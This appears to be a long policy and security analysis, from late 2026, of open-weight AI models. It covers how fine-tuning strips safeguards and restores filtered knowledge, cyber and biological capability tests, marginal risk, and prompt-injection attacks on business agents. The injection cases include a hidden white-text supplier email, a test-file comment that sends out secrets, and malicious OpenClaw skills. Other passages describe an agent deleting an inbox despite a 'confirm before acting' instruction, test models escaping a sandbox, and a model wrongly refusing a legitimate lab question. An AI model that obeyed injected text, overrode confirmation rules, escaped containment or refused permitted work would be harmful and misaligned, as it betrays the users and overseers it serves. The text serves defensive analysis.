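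Filtering worked as its designers intended. The unfiltered models got better at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins as they grew from the smallest size to the largest. The filtered models improved only 36% as much, but 99% as much on other proteins. Most of the loss, however, came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, and filtering barely changed predictions for the influenza family.

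The researchers next trained the filtered models on the missing viral sequences until they matched the unfiltered ones. For the largest model, the most expensive recovery took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 chip and cost $47 to $79. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, it used less than 0.5% of the original training compute. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) concludes that filtering is effective and selective but "not necessarily durable", and notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify open release.

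Recovery cost more for larger models. If the cost kept rising in proportion to size, restoring a model with K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would cost about $44,000 to $74,000. This is a long extrapolation from small protein models to a language model nearly a thousand times larger. Even if the estimate is right, a government could afford that amount, though a student could not.

Amodei considers a newer approach promising, and it comes from his own company's work with the research firm AE Studio. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes adding small modules to a model, one for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology papers, the virology module always learns from them, while the shared weights learn from them only part of the time. Most of the specialised knowledge therefore collects in the module. The developer can later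 delete the module to remove most of the capability, or leave it in place for a vetted laboratory. Since each module can be kept or deleted, one training run with four subjects gives 16 versions of the model.

The team built models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters. In an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, deleting a module worked about as well as never training on the subject. When half the training data had no labels, the method worked better than filtering. On the subject meant to be removed, the model with its module deleted performed as well as a normal model given 60% of its training, compared with 85% for the filtered model, because a filter lets through whatever nobody has labelled. This difference matters in practice because no developer can label every document on the web correctly.

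The evidence on tampering is weaker. The researchers gave their imagined attacker about half a million tokens, and the models held up roughly as well as filtered ones. The attack on the Deep Ignorance models used about 600 times as much text. Roland and colleagues say that they were modelling a limited adversary, and that someone with more data or computing power should be able to recover part of what they removed. According to *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, Anthropic has not used the method in any Claude model and isn't sure that it ever will. It may also be impossible to separate some dangerous knowledge from useful knowledge, since a model that can repair a memory error in a program has to understand how such errors arise.

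| Protection | Does it come with the weights? | How much further training it survived |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers, monitoring and account bans | No | Not applicable, because the user simply runs the model without them |
| Refusal training | Yes | A few hundred steps at most, at negligible cost |
| "Unlearning", which suppresses knowledge after training | Yes | Mostly reversed with about 0.5 million tokens in the test by Roland and colleagues |
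| Removable modules, up to 5 billion parameters | Yes, if the developer deletes the module first | Resisted about 0.5 million tokens as well as filtering did; larger attacks untested |
| Filtered training data, language model of 6.9 billion parameters | Yes | Up to 10,000 steps or about 300 million tokens, roughly $50 |
| Filtered training data, protein model of 3 billion parameters | Yes | 12 to 20 hours on one chip, $47 to $79 |

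A competent attacker with the right data can cheaply undo any protection published so far, at least at the model sizes researchers have tested. The better protections still have some value, because most people who might misuse a model lack both the skill to train one and the necessary data.

### Attackers and defenders in cybersecurity

The fourth premise needs to be assessed separately for cyber and biological attacks, and the evidence on cyber attacks is much better. In the July test, CAISI and AISI tested Kimi K3 on 41 recent flaws in the part of Chrome that runs programs from web pages, asking it to turn each flaw into a working exploit. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the strongest open model a month earlier. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, which is letting an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. The leading closed models, tested with their safeguards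 switched off, achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

The testers also used a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". A complete attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. CAISI concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. The simulation had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so it probably overstates what K3 could do against a bank. It looks more like the network of a pump manufacturer with one part-time administrator.

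K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is stronger. On 8 December AISI reported that it performed comparably to Claude Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with better defences, though neither model completed the hardest one (AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026)). On 12 June the American government had barred foreigners from using Mythos 5 and one other model. Anyone in the world could download K3.1 Pro from 4 November, 145 days after the ban.

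Moonshot said that it had tried to reduce the danger by cutting hacking data before it released the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). It is impossible to tell how much the cut achieved without testing the same model with that data left in. The model was evidently still very capable afterwards. Hacking skill may be entangled with programming skill, because a model that can write and debug large programs has learned much of what an intruder needs.

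Sceptics doubt that high scores on cyber tests predict real-world harm. Epoch AI notes their point that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Anthropic's Mythos Preview on a range of these tests, yet its launch did not lead to a catastrophe. This is a fair reason not to treat benchmarks as forecasts. But GPT-5.5 is a closed model whose provider can monitor its use and ban users, so its launch is weak evidence of what happens when no provider controls a model with the same capability. K3.1 Pro is a better test, but its weights have been public for only a month.

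The open letter's signatories argue that defenders need models comparable to the attackers'. But even when both sides have equal models, the result can depend on how fast people install repairs. Suppose 10,000 factories use the same control program, and it contains a serious flaw. The program's maintainers and a criminal group have the same model, and both find the flaw on Monday. The maintainers publish a repair on Tuesday, and 9,000 factories install it within a month, but the criminals can still attack the other 1,000.

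A head start for defenders would therefore help more than equality. AISI estimated in July that leading open models were four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capability, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Its December results suggest that the gap has roughly held. During those months, a maintainer with access to the best closed model can find and fix flaws before criminals get a similar model without safeguards. The pump maker benefits from the delay if it installs updates within weeks, but not if its production line runs on software that nobody has updated since 2019.

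The letter's argument is stronger where closed providers will not serve the defenders, as Hugging Face found in July. *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), by the London law firm Mishcon de Reya, points out that OpenAI had made the attacking models less likely to refuse cyber requests for its test, so they were less restricted than the models the defenders first tried. OpenAI did not identify the problem for about ten days. The firm adds that commercial models regularly refuse to help with authorised security tests, even when the tester has the owner's written permission, and that running open weights locally is currently the only reliable way to do them.

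This shows that some defenders need a capable model without the usual refusals, but not that everyone does. Mishcon de Reya itself would prefer tiered access, with accountability for users, to a choice between open models and a "walled garden". Until providers offer tiered access, open weights will meet those defenders' need, which is a real benefit.

The firm also argues that closed weights only delay attackers, since open alternatives improve and well-funded attackers will steal or train the models they want. That seems right, but in cybersecurity defenders can use the delay to repair software.

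### Biological risk

Defences against biological attacks take much longer to deploy than software updates. Amodei worries that a sufficiently capable model might let someone quickly weaponise a pandemic-level virus with widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. His example is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped up the development and delivery of COVID-19 vaccines. Scientists designed the first of those vaccines within weeks in early 2020, but testing, manufacturing and delivering them took most of that year for the first patients and far longer for most of the world. A five-month lead over open models would not be enough time for this work.

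The claim about attackers is harder to check. Amodei states it conditionally, as something models "may be able" to do once they are capable enough. An attacker would also need laboratory skill, equipment and living material. A model that answers questions well may still be unable to guide a beginner through lab work that fails for reasons not covered in any manual. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its cyber results, so K3.1 Pro's performance on simulated networks isn't evidence that it is dangerous in biology.

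The most useful public test of an open model's biological danger is still the one OpenAI ran before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI acted as a well-equipped adversary would, rather than testing the model as customers would receive it. The company trained gpt-oss to be as capable as it could make it on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to a web browser, and did the same for cybersecurity with capture-the-flag hacking challenges. It then compared the altered models with existing open and closed ones. The altered gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below its "High" level of biological risk.

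This design directly addresses the first premise, because it assumes that the safeguards will fail and measures what the model can do without them. OpenAI also has better engineers and more computing power than nearly any criminal, so attackers would have struggled to do better at the time. However, the company tested its own product against its own threshold, and it measured performance on evaluations instead of what a person could make in a laboratory. The finding also applies to a model that is now sixteen months old. It does not support the release of K3.1 Pro, which would need the same test.

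The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* reports that the British and American government institutes and the leading developers now treat a major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical terror attack as a credible concern. However, nobody has published an estimate of its probability that deserves much confidence.

Defenders in biology need models too, and safeguards can get in their way. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) describes a researcher's test of several models on a question about a laboratory method that removes human cells from a patient's sample so that doctors can identify the microbes in it. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while four open models and the older Claude Opus 5 answered. The researcher's colleague, an expert who had written the question, gave K3 and DeepSeek's model 85% each and Opus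 5 75%. One question marked by one person isn't enough to rank the models, but the refusal was plainly a mistake, and it delayed a scientist doing work that helps patients.

Vetted access is one way to address this. In May 2026 OpenAI expanded access to GPT-Rosalind, a model for the life sciences, for approved developers and American government partners who work on biodefence (OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*). Removable modules would also allow this, since a developer could publish the weights without the virology module and give vaccine laboratories access to the complete model. A small laboratory in a country with no agreement with the developer might still be left out, and its scientists would have good reason to prefer an open model that answers their questions.

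The case for keeping weights closed is stronger in biology than in cybersecurity, even though the evidence is thinner. The possible harm is larger, defence is slower, and the knowledge does not go out of date. The case also concerns a small part of what a model knows, and most companies would lose nothing if K3 knew less about viruses.

### Marginal risk

Criminals could attack companies and look up dangerous biology before anyone released an open model. In 2024 Sayash Kapoor and colleagues proposed focusing the debate on marginal risk, the harm that a release adds to what people could already do with closed models or older technology such as web search. They asked analysts to name a specific threat, describe the existing risk and defences, show evidence that the open model increases the risk, consider how easily people could defend against the added risk, and state their assumptions. These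 steps are useful because a model's answers can look alarming even when its release adds little risk, as when it only repeats what is in a library book.

The result depends on what the analyst compares the model with. An open model that equals a closed one adds no new capability, but it can still add risk, because the closed model's provider screens requests and bans users. So although gpt-oss did worse than o3, that alone would not have shown that its marginal risk was small. It also matters that OpenAI rated o3 below its "High" level, because this suggests that even an unguarded o3 would have been tolerable.

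The problem is harder when many developers release models one after another, because small increases in risk compound. Suppose 1,000 people in the world could carry out a certain attack, and each new open model raises that number by 10% over the best model already available. Every developer can truthfully say that its release made only a small difference, but after 24 releases the number is 1,000 × 1.1²⁴, or about 9,850. Something like this has happened in cybersecurity this year, though with larger increases. In June the best open model reached step 11 of the simulated attack, in July K3 reached step 17, and by November K3.1 Pro matched a closed model that had been at the frontier in June.

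When models are released one after another, the small increases in risk add up to the total, and an observer who kept a running count would notice. They don't add up to the total when models are released together. Suppose three developers are about to publish equally capable models in the same week, and any one of the models would enable the same 500 additional people to carry out an attack. Each developer correctly reasons that its own marginal risk is zero because the other two will publish anyway. The marginal risks therefore sum to zero, even though the releases together enable 500 more people to carry out the attack.

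The developers in this example have all assessed their risk honestly and calculated it correctly. Marginal risk measures what happens if one developer alone withholds its model. It is the wrong measure for a government or an industry group that could ask all three to do so, because that decision requires a comparison with a world in which none of the models is public. An assessor can allow for this by also measuring each release against a fixed baseline, such as the open models available in January 2026, so that the figures show gradual growth in risk.

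"Somebody else will release it soon" is a claim about timing and needs the same scrutiny. If a rival would publish an equivalent model three months later anyway, the release brings the danger forward by three months. That could matter a good deal if the danger is a software flaw that maintainers are already repairing. For a biological capability that will stay dangerous for decades, a three-month delay achieves little unless the rival can also be persuaded to wait.

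### Accidental loss of safeguards

Most companies will never try to remove a model's safeguards, but they may do so by accident. EleutherAI's researchers describe the usual safeguards on open models as trivial to bypass through fine-tuning, "even accidentally", probably because fine-tuning changes the same weights that make the model refuse requests. If the pump manufacturer trains K3 on 5,000 past requests, and the right answer in every example is to place the order, the model learns which valve fits which pump, but it may also learn to always do as it is asked.

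Training a model on one subject can make it worse at others, even when the examples are harmless. When Maiwald and colleagues retrained their protein models on viral sequences, the models became slightly worse at non-viral ones. The decline was less than a tenth of the improvement on viral proteins, and a company that tested only the subject it trained on would have missed it.

A modified model therefore needs new safety tests, because the developer's published results apply only to the original. For the purchasing agent, the company could write 500 requests that it should refuse, such as approving an invoice that doesn't match the order or telling one supplier what another has quoted, and run them on the model before and after fine-tuning. If the original refuses 490 and the modified version refuses 450, the drop is too large to be chance, and it can occur even if the modified version picks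 the right valve every time. The company should repeat the test after each round of fine-tuning, however small, because no one can predict how much more training it would take to remove a refusal.

Fine-tuning doesn't affect protections outside the weights, such as the harness's spending limit or a classifier that the company runs alongside the model. This is a good reason to put the most important limits there. An advantage of fine-tuning a closed model through the provider's service is that the provider's own filters stay in place.

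### Declining a model that is already public

The misuse argument is about a developer's decision to release weights. The pump manufacturer is deciding whether to use K3.1 Pro, which is already public. If the company refuses, criminals can still download the model just as easily. Amodei makes the same point about bans on business use.

A company might still have reasons to decline the model. Its payments to hosts and its praise could encourage developers to release more capable weights next year, although one company's influence on Moonshot must be tiny. It might also judge the model unsafe for its own work, because of hidden faults it cannot rule out or safeguards it would have to add. The company can test for and limit these risks of use, but it can't reduce the risk of release by choosing a different supplier.

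A company makes both decisions when it publishes a model that it has modified. If a biotechnology firm fine-tunes an open model on its own virus research and posts the weights to help other scientists, it cannot recall them, just as Moonshot cannot recall K3. Before posting the weights, the firm should run the kind of worst-case test that OpenAI ran on gpt-oss. If it keeps the modified weights on its own servers, it can still delete them.

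## Securing an agent that can act inside a company

Even if a company checks its model for hidden triggers and restores any safeguards lost in fine-tuning, strangers may still be able to turn the agent against the company, because it reads messages from outside and holds passwords to company systems. Most of the danger comes from that access and would be much the same with a rented, closed agent. A company that runs the software itself takes on further risks, and public weights add a few more. Discussions of OpenClaw often do not separate these risks, although an installation that anyone on the internet can reach is unsafe whether it is connected to Claude or to Kimi K3.

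### How a poisoned email becomes an order

In a prompt injection, an attacker writes instructions into something that an agent will read, such as an email, a file or a web page, and the agent carries them out as if they came from its owner. CAISI, which tests AI for the US government, calls the result agent hijacking. Its paper *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* traces the problem to how people currently build agents, because the harness generally has to combine the developer's trusted instructions and outside material in a single input. Developers train models to give the trusted instructions priority, but nothing in the input enforces that priority.

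Suppose the pump manufacturer's agent asks for quotes on valves. One reply contains a note below the prices, written in white text on a white background and addressed to automated purchasing systems. The note states that, to qualify for the discount, the buyer must send its file of current supplier prices to the address below. A human buyer would not see the note, but the agent receives the words without their colours, so the model processes them like the rest of the email.

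| Step | What happens | A limit that could stop it | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the email | The harness adds the text to the model's input, next to the company's instructions | A filter that removes hidden text and flags commands | A command worded like an ordinary business request |
| The model treats the note as an order | It produces a tool call to open the price file | Training that teaches the model to ignore instructions in outside material | An attack written for that particular model |
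| The harness uses a stored credential | The file server sees a valid login and hands over the file | A password that opens only the folder for incoming quotes | Anything in that folder |
| The agent sends the data out | The mail server sees a normal message from a company account | A list of permitted recipients, or a human who approves attachments | Mail to an approved supplier whose account the attacker controls |

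Limiting which files an agent's password can open and whom the agent can send messages to is more dependable than filters and model training. If the password does not open the company's price file, the agent cannot read it, however persuasive an attacker's email is. Filters and training depend on how the email is interpreted, so an attacker can keep rewording it until one version works.

The company can apply all of these limits to an open or a closed model, and it can give a rented agent a restricted mailbox as easily as it can give one to OpenClaw. But if it rents the whole agent, including the harness, it can restrict tool calls only through the settings the provider offers.

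The company also needs a way to notice an attack. After sending the file, the agent might tell the buyer only that three quotes have arrived. The extra email would appear in the log of tool calls, which the buyer has little reason to open.

An attacker who wants money could try to make the agent place orders. The $5,000 limit applies to each order separately, so it would allow 40 orders of $4,900 in one night, or $196,000 in total. The harness therefore also needs a daily spending limit.

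Coding agents face the same attack through the files they work on. In an example from Snyk's *How We Evaluate Model Risk*, a user asks an agent to repair a failing test. The test file contains a comment with an instruction for automated agents to first run a command, which would send the project's stored secrets to an outside server. The agent's own instructions forbid it to send the project's contents outside. With no other limit in place, the secrets stay safe only if the model follows those instructions instead of the comment.

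### OpenClaw's record

OpenClaw's worst early problem was that outsiders could reach its control panels over the internet, which had little to do with language models. In February 2026 the security firm SecurityScorecard searched for these panels and found more than 40,000 exposed installations in the first 24 hours, according to its *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface*. They were spread over 28,663 internet addresses in 76 countries (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reported that 12,812 of the installations, about a third, were open to remote code execution, which lets an outsider run programs on the machine.

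The magazine also reported that 63% of the installations were vulnerable, while SecurityScorecard's own page gives 35.4%. The higher figure probably includes less serious weaknesses. Jeremy Turner, who heads the firm's threat research, said that exposure usually falls after a first scan, as owners install fixes. It rose with OpenClaw because new users arrived faster than existing ones secured their machines.

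An attacker who takes over one of these machines gets whatever access the agent already has, without needing to trick the model. SecurityScorecard sells data on such exposures, so it gains from alarming numbers, but anyone with a scanner can check whether a control panel responds. A scan reveals less about what the panel gives access to, and some of the 40,000 must have been hobbyists' machines with nothing worth stealing.

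The next problem was add-ons called skills, which OpenClaw users can install from ClawHub, a marketplace, and which are written by strangers. Koi Security audited 2,857 skills and found 341 malicious ones, about 12%, according to The Hacker News (2026). Of these, 335 listed another program as a prerequisite that was actually Atomic Stealer, malware that steals data from Apple computers. ClawHub responded by screening skills with VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, and with a scanner called ClawScan.

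Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, then examined the marketplace between February and May and found five malicious skills that the screening had not blocked. Two posed as assistants for financial traders and used almost the same false prerequisite as the earlier campaign. A third had 22 megabytes of padding after the malicious part, added because many scanners skip very large files.

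The remaining two skills worked mainly through the agent's instructions. One posed as a financial adviser. It told the agent to fetch a list of about 60 products from its author's website before answering any question, and always to use links that earned the author a commission. The other got agents to pool cryptocurrency in its operator's wallet and help launch a token that the operator had bought first, at the lowest price.

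A malware scanner can easily miss a harmful instruction written in plain sentences. A skill for comparing valve suppliers could include an instruction for the pump maker's agent to prefer one of them, without containing any malicious code. An employee could find the instruction by reading the skill, which is an advantage of open add-ons. But the author of the financial skill could change the product list on the website after a customer had read and approved the file. Unit 42 therefore recommends monitoring the agent's outgoing connections as well as reading its skills line by line.

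After Unit 42 reported the five skills, ClawHub deleted them and banned their publishers. Five examples do not show what share of the marketplace's skills is malicious, so they cannot show how much it has improved since Koi found that 12% of its sample was malicious. Palo Alto Networks, which owns Unit 42, also sells protection against these attacks, including Koi's product. In June, ClawHub added Nvidia as another screening partner.

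The best-known OpenClaw accident happened without an attacker. In February, Summer Yue, a director of alignment and safety research at Meta, told her agent to "confirm before acting" and then watched it "speedrun deleting" her inbox, according to her post quoted in Fortune (2026). She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer where it was working.

Yue suspected that the inbox was too large. When a long session fills the space a model has for text, the harness compresses the earlier part, which is called context compaction. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* describes this as the possible cause. The instruction to ask first was probably lost in the compression. Yue had also deleted the "be proactive" instructions she found in the agent's files, and she wondered whether she had missed one.

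An instruction in a prompt is therefore a weak safeguard, even when everyone is honest. If the mail tool itself had required a person to approve each deletion, the agent could not have deleted mail without approval, even after it lost the instruction. A company should also be able to cut off the agent's mailbox access from any device.

None of these failures depended on the model's weights being public. A closed agent could make the same mistake as Yue's, because its harness also has to shorten long histories and its model can also ignore instructions. It would be equally vulnerable to poisoned emails. Malicious add-ons can affect any agent that accepts them from strangers, though a provider that runs the whole service can remove a bad one for every customer at once. According to Unit 42, some of the early OpenClaw malware stayed active after users had removed the skill, because it had scheduled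 itself to run again. The exposed control panels are the one failure that renting would largely have prevented, because the provider administers the servers.

Turner, of SecurityScorecard, advises companies to treat each agent as an additional identity inside the organisation, with its own access and potential for misuse. An attacker who hijacks an agent gets its access, just as they would by deceiving a new employee.

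### Official hijacking tests

Since January 2025, CAISI has measured how often attackers can hijack agents. It first tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a closed model that was then among the best at resisting such attacks, using AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces from ETH Zurich. In each scenario, the agent works on a legitimate task, such as answering email, and comes across text containing instructions to do something harmful. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out those instructions.

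The strongest attack already in AgentDojo succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and British government testers then wrote new attacks for this model, developing them on some of the tasks and measuring them on held-out tasks. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. A low success rate for known attacks is therefore a poor guide to what an attacker can achieve by taking the time to write new ones, whether or not the model is open.

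In September 2025 CAISI published its evaluation of three DeepSeek models. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of them, were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on the American frontier models. In the simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' login details. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek sent a two-factor login code to an attacker in 37% of cases, compared with 4% for the American models. DeepSeek V3.1 produced phishing emails in 48% of attempts, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

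The Commerce Secretary, whose department includes CAISI, presented the evaluation as evidence that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The measured differences are large enough to take seriously despite the politics. But DeepSeek's models differed from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 in training as well as openness, so the results can't show how much of the difference comes from openness. The evaluation also included OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss, and a hijacking rate for that model alone would be better evidence about openness than DeepSeek's average.

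A newer result suggests that training matters a good deal. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) tested a Chinese open-weight model released in June. The agent worked in a simulated office with made-up emails, calendar entries and documents. CAISI tried 31 public attacks, with four harmful tasks and three places to hide the instructions. For each combination of task and hiding place, it chose the most effective attack on one set of scenarios and measured it on another. None of the attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. The finding is more credible because CAISI, a government body, had described Chinese AI as dangerous the year before and had no obvious reason to flatter this model.

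CAISI then used an automated system to search for attacks tailored to each model, with one harmful task, one hiding place and five separate runs. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more rounds than the other open models but fewer than the closed American ones. The comparison needs care because CAISI tested the closed models with their providers' additional filters switched on and the open ones without any. The open models' setup is realistic for a company that downloads the weights and adds no filter. A company that installed its own filter might get a better result, but the test does not show how much better.

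CAISI's evaluations of Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro mainly covered capability and did not report hijacking rates. Its July test of Kimi K3 focused on the model's ability to attack other systems. The pump manufacturer therefore can't infer K3's hijacking rate from CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 or R1, and would have to test its own agent.

A public competition offers the broadest evidence that closed models are vulnerable to hijacking too. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 frontier models, and every model failed at least once, according to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. Failure rates varied sharply, and more capable models were not consistently safer. Attacks developed against robust models often worked on less robust ones, but the reverse was rare.

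Public weights give an attacker one advantage, the chance to practise in private. Someone who knows that the pump maker uses K3 can download the model, build a similar agent and try thousands of emails on it before sending one. An attacker can also practise on a closed model by buying access, but the provider might notice thousands of attempts and close the account. The pattern in the competition suggests that practising this way mainly endangers companies that use the same model or a weaker one. A company can make the practice less useful by keeping its filters and instructions secret, but it should not rely on their staying secret.

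### Nvidia's NemoClaw and OpenShell

To address these problems, Nvidia offers NemoClaw, a package for running OpenClaw. Nvidia's *What OpenClaw Agents Mean for Every Organization* describes NemoClaw's default settings for networking, data access and security as "hardened". Such defaults should help with exposed control panels, because many owners never change a program's settings.

The package's runtime, OpenShell, keeps the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose limits the company sets by writing policies. Delgado, writing for Nvidia, gives the example of a coding agent that may edit and test one project but can't touch the rest of the computer. The agent doesn't have to ask for permission at every step within those limits. This matters because people who have to approve 200 requests a day soon approve them without reading them.

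In the poisoned email attack, OpenShell acts after the model has been fooled. A file policy could stop the agent from opening the price list, and a network policy could stop it from contacting an unfamiliar server. Neither would necessarily stop the agent from emailing the list through the company's own mail server, which it needs for its work. The company would still have to restrict recipients in the mail tool or the harness.

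With NemoClaw's privacy router, the pump maker could keep requests about its unpublished designs on its own machine and send general questions to Claude. Somebody has to define which requests are private, and a mistake in that definition would send designs to the cloud. The router protects data only from the cloud provider, so a hijacked local model that can send email can still send the designs to a thief.

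Nvidia says that organisations must be able to monitor their agents, inspect each step, audit actions and intervene. Logs are particularly useful for OpenClaw because it runs at regular intervals, checks its task list and acts if there is something to do, without waiting for a request. An attack may therefore happen at three in the morning. A log will help investigators the next day, but it will not prevent the loss unless it triggers an automatic alarm.

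All of this is Nvidia's description of its own product's design, and it includes no measurements. The company calls NemoClaw a "reference implementation" and a "blueprint" for deploying agents more securely, which is a weaker claim than Huang's assurance in March that OpenClaw was now "enterprise ready". The list of ten adopters in Nvidia's December press release shows commercial interest, but a company could be listed without having tested the runtime against an attacker.

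A useful test would run the same attacks on the same agent with and without OpenShell and count the harmful actions completed in each case. The testers would also have to count the legitimate tasks that the policies blocked, because policies could prevent every harmful action by blocking everything the agent tries to do. They would need to attack the runtime as well as the model, because isolation can fail, as it did when OpenAI's test models escaped from their sandbox in July.

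### Permissions, monitoring and testing

Huang returned to the subject at a panel in Washington on 2 December, with participants from CrowdStrike, Palantir, Hugging Face and the Department of War. EconoTimes reported that he wanted agents to have only the minimum permissions and to be monitored continuously. Before release, he also wanted red teams to attack the system and blue teams to defend it in a digital twin, a simulated copy of the real environment.

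If each attack has an independent 1% chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. The table also covers a model that is ten times as robust and one that is 12 times as easy to hijack, the ratio CAISI found for DeepSeek.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 200 attempts | 2,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 18% | 86% |
| 1% | 10% | 87% | over 99.9% |
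| 12% | 72% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A more robust model helps most when the attacker gets few chances. Ten attempts will probably all fail if each has a 1% chance of success, but at least one will probably succeed if the chance is 12%. Over 2,000 attempts, an attacker will probably succeed even at a rate of 0.1%, and sending 2,000 emails costs almost nothing.

Real attempts are not fully independent. In CAISI's 2025 test, attacks aimed at five harmful tasks had an average success rate of 57% on one attempt and 80% when the testers tried each attack 25 times. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance, at least one of 25 would almost certainly succeed, so some attacks evidently kept failing when repeated. The 87% figure is therefore too high for an attacker who sends the same email 200 times, but an attacker can also change the wording after each failure.

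A company has to expect that an attack will occasionally succeed, and minimum permissions limit the damage when one does. If the purchasing agent can read the whole mailbox and make payments from the accounting system, one hijacking could expose every supplier contract and empty an account. Suppose instead that the agent can read only incoming quotes, write only to approved suppliers, and order no more than $5,000 at a time and $15,000 a day. Attacks would succeed just as often, but the most damage they could do in a day would be $15,000 of unwanted valves and some leaked quotes.

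These restrictions can also block legitimate work. If a new supplier offers a better valve, the agent can't write to it until someone has added the address. Balancing security and usefulness is harder for a general assistant than for a purchasing agent. Quartz noted that OpenClaw's agents need sweeping permissions over files and accounts to do their jobs, and that a compromised one can therefore do real harm. Huang's advice thus fits poorly with his picture of OpenClaw as an operating system for everything an employee does. A company can follow his advice more easily with several narrow agents, each with its own password, than with one agent that has access to everything.

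Monitoring can reduce the number of attempts an attacker gets. If each suspicious email has a 1% chance of success, blocking the sender after 20 of them cuts the overall chance of a success from 87% to 18%. This works only if the monitor also records failed attacks, because the data may be gone once one succeeds. An attacker can use many addresses, so the monitor should check for similar content as well as repeated senders.

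Testing in a simulated copy gives a rough estimate of the success rate per attempt. If the pump maker builds a fake mailbox and ordering system, runs 300 independent attacks and sees no success, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 1%. At that rate, there would be an 87% chance that at least one of 200 real attempts succeeds. The bound applies only to the kinds of attack that the red team tried.

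The company can learn more by testing the limits separately from the model. A member of the red team takes the place of a hijacked model and chooses the tool calls. If the tester cannot get the price file out of the simulated company or spend more than $15,000 in a day, a hijacked model probably can't either, unless it finds a route the tester missed. A company with an open harness can run this test whether it uses K3 or Claude. A company that rents the entire agent can check the permissions of the agent's accounts, but it needs the provider's cooperation to replace the model with a tester.

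## What governments have proposed and adopted

A law can limit a company's choice between K3 and Claude. In December 2026, private American companies could still use any open model, but federal civilian agencies could no longer use DeepSeek's. The European Union regulates the developers of large models and exempts some open models from part of its rules. China promotes open weights and regulates the public services that firms build on them.

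### Five targets for a rule

A rule on open models can target the publication of weights, the use of a model, the country it comes from, how its developer trained it, or what it can do in tests. The target largely determines which harm the rule can prevent.

If the worry is that criminals will use K3 to break into factories, a rule on publication could have helped if it had bound Moonshot before 27 July. A ban on use by American companies would not help, because the criminals would ignore it. Punishing Moonshot for the way it trained K3 might slow its next model, but the criminals would still have K3. If the worry is a hidden trigger in the pump manufacturer's copy, a rule on use addresses it directly.

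Politicians often fail to distinguish between these harms. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026) warns about American companies that use Chinese models, and cites attacks on several of South Korea's largest banks this autumn. The attacker reportedly used an open-source Chinese hacking tool with a DeepSeek model. The committees investigated Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, but restricting these companies would not have stopped the attacker.

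| Measure | Target | Harm it could prevent | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies | Origin and use | Leaks and faults in government systems | Adopted in October 2026 |
| Pentagon ban on contracts with listed Chinese firms | Origin | Military dependence on those firms | In force since June 2026 |
| Removing all "foreign adversary" AI from federal systems | Origin and use | The same leaks and faults, from more developers | A bill, not passed by 19 October |
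| Keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure | Origin and use | Faults in essential services | Recommended in November 2026 |
| Security guarantees and liability for hosts of Chinese models | Origin and use | Uncompensated losses from a breach | Considered in 2025 and dropped |
| Sanctions for covert distillation | Training | Copying of closed models | Threatened in July 2026 |
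| Controls on chip exports to China | Training | A rival state's overtaking the United States | In force; Anthropic wants them tighter |
| Voluntary American review before release | Capabilities | Release of a dangerous closed model | In place since August 2026 |
| Mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models | Capabilities, before publication | Misuse and loss of control | Proposed |
| EU duties for developers of large models | Training compute, as a stand-in for capabilities | Misuse, accidents and poor documentation | In force; enforceable since August 2026 |
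| Chinese limits on exporting weights | Publication | Loss of Chinese technology to rivals | Reportedly under consideration |

Many American measures target models by country of origin, perhaps because origin is the easiest criterion to check. That is reasonable if the fear is that the Chinese government will pressure a developer, but origin is a poor guide to ordinary security, since Chinese models have differed widely from one another in tests of secure coding and resistance to hijacking.

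### The American dispute over Kimi K3

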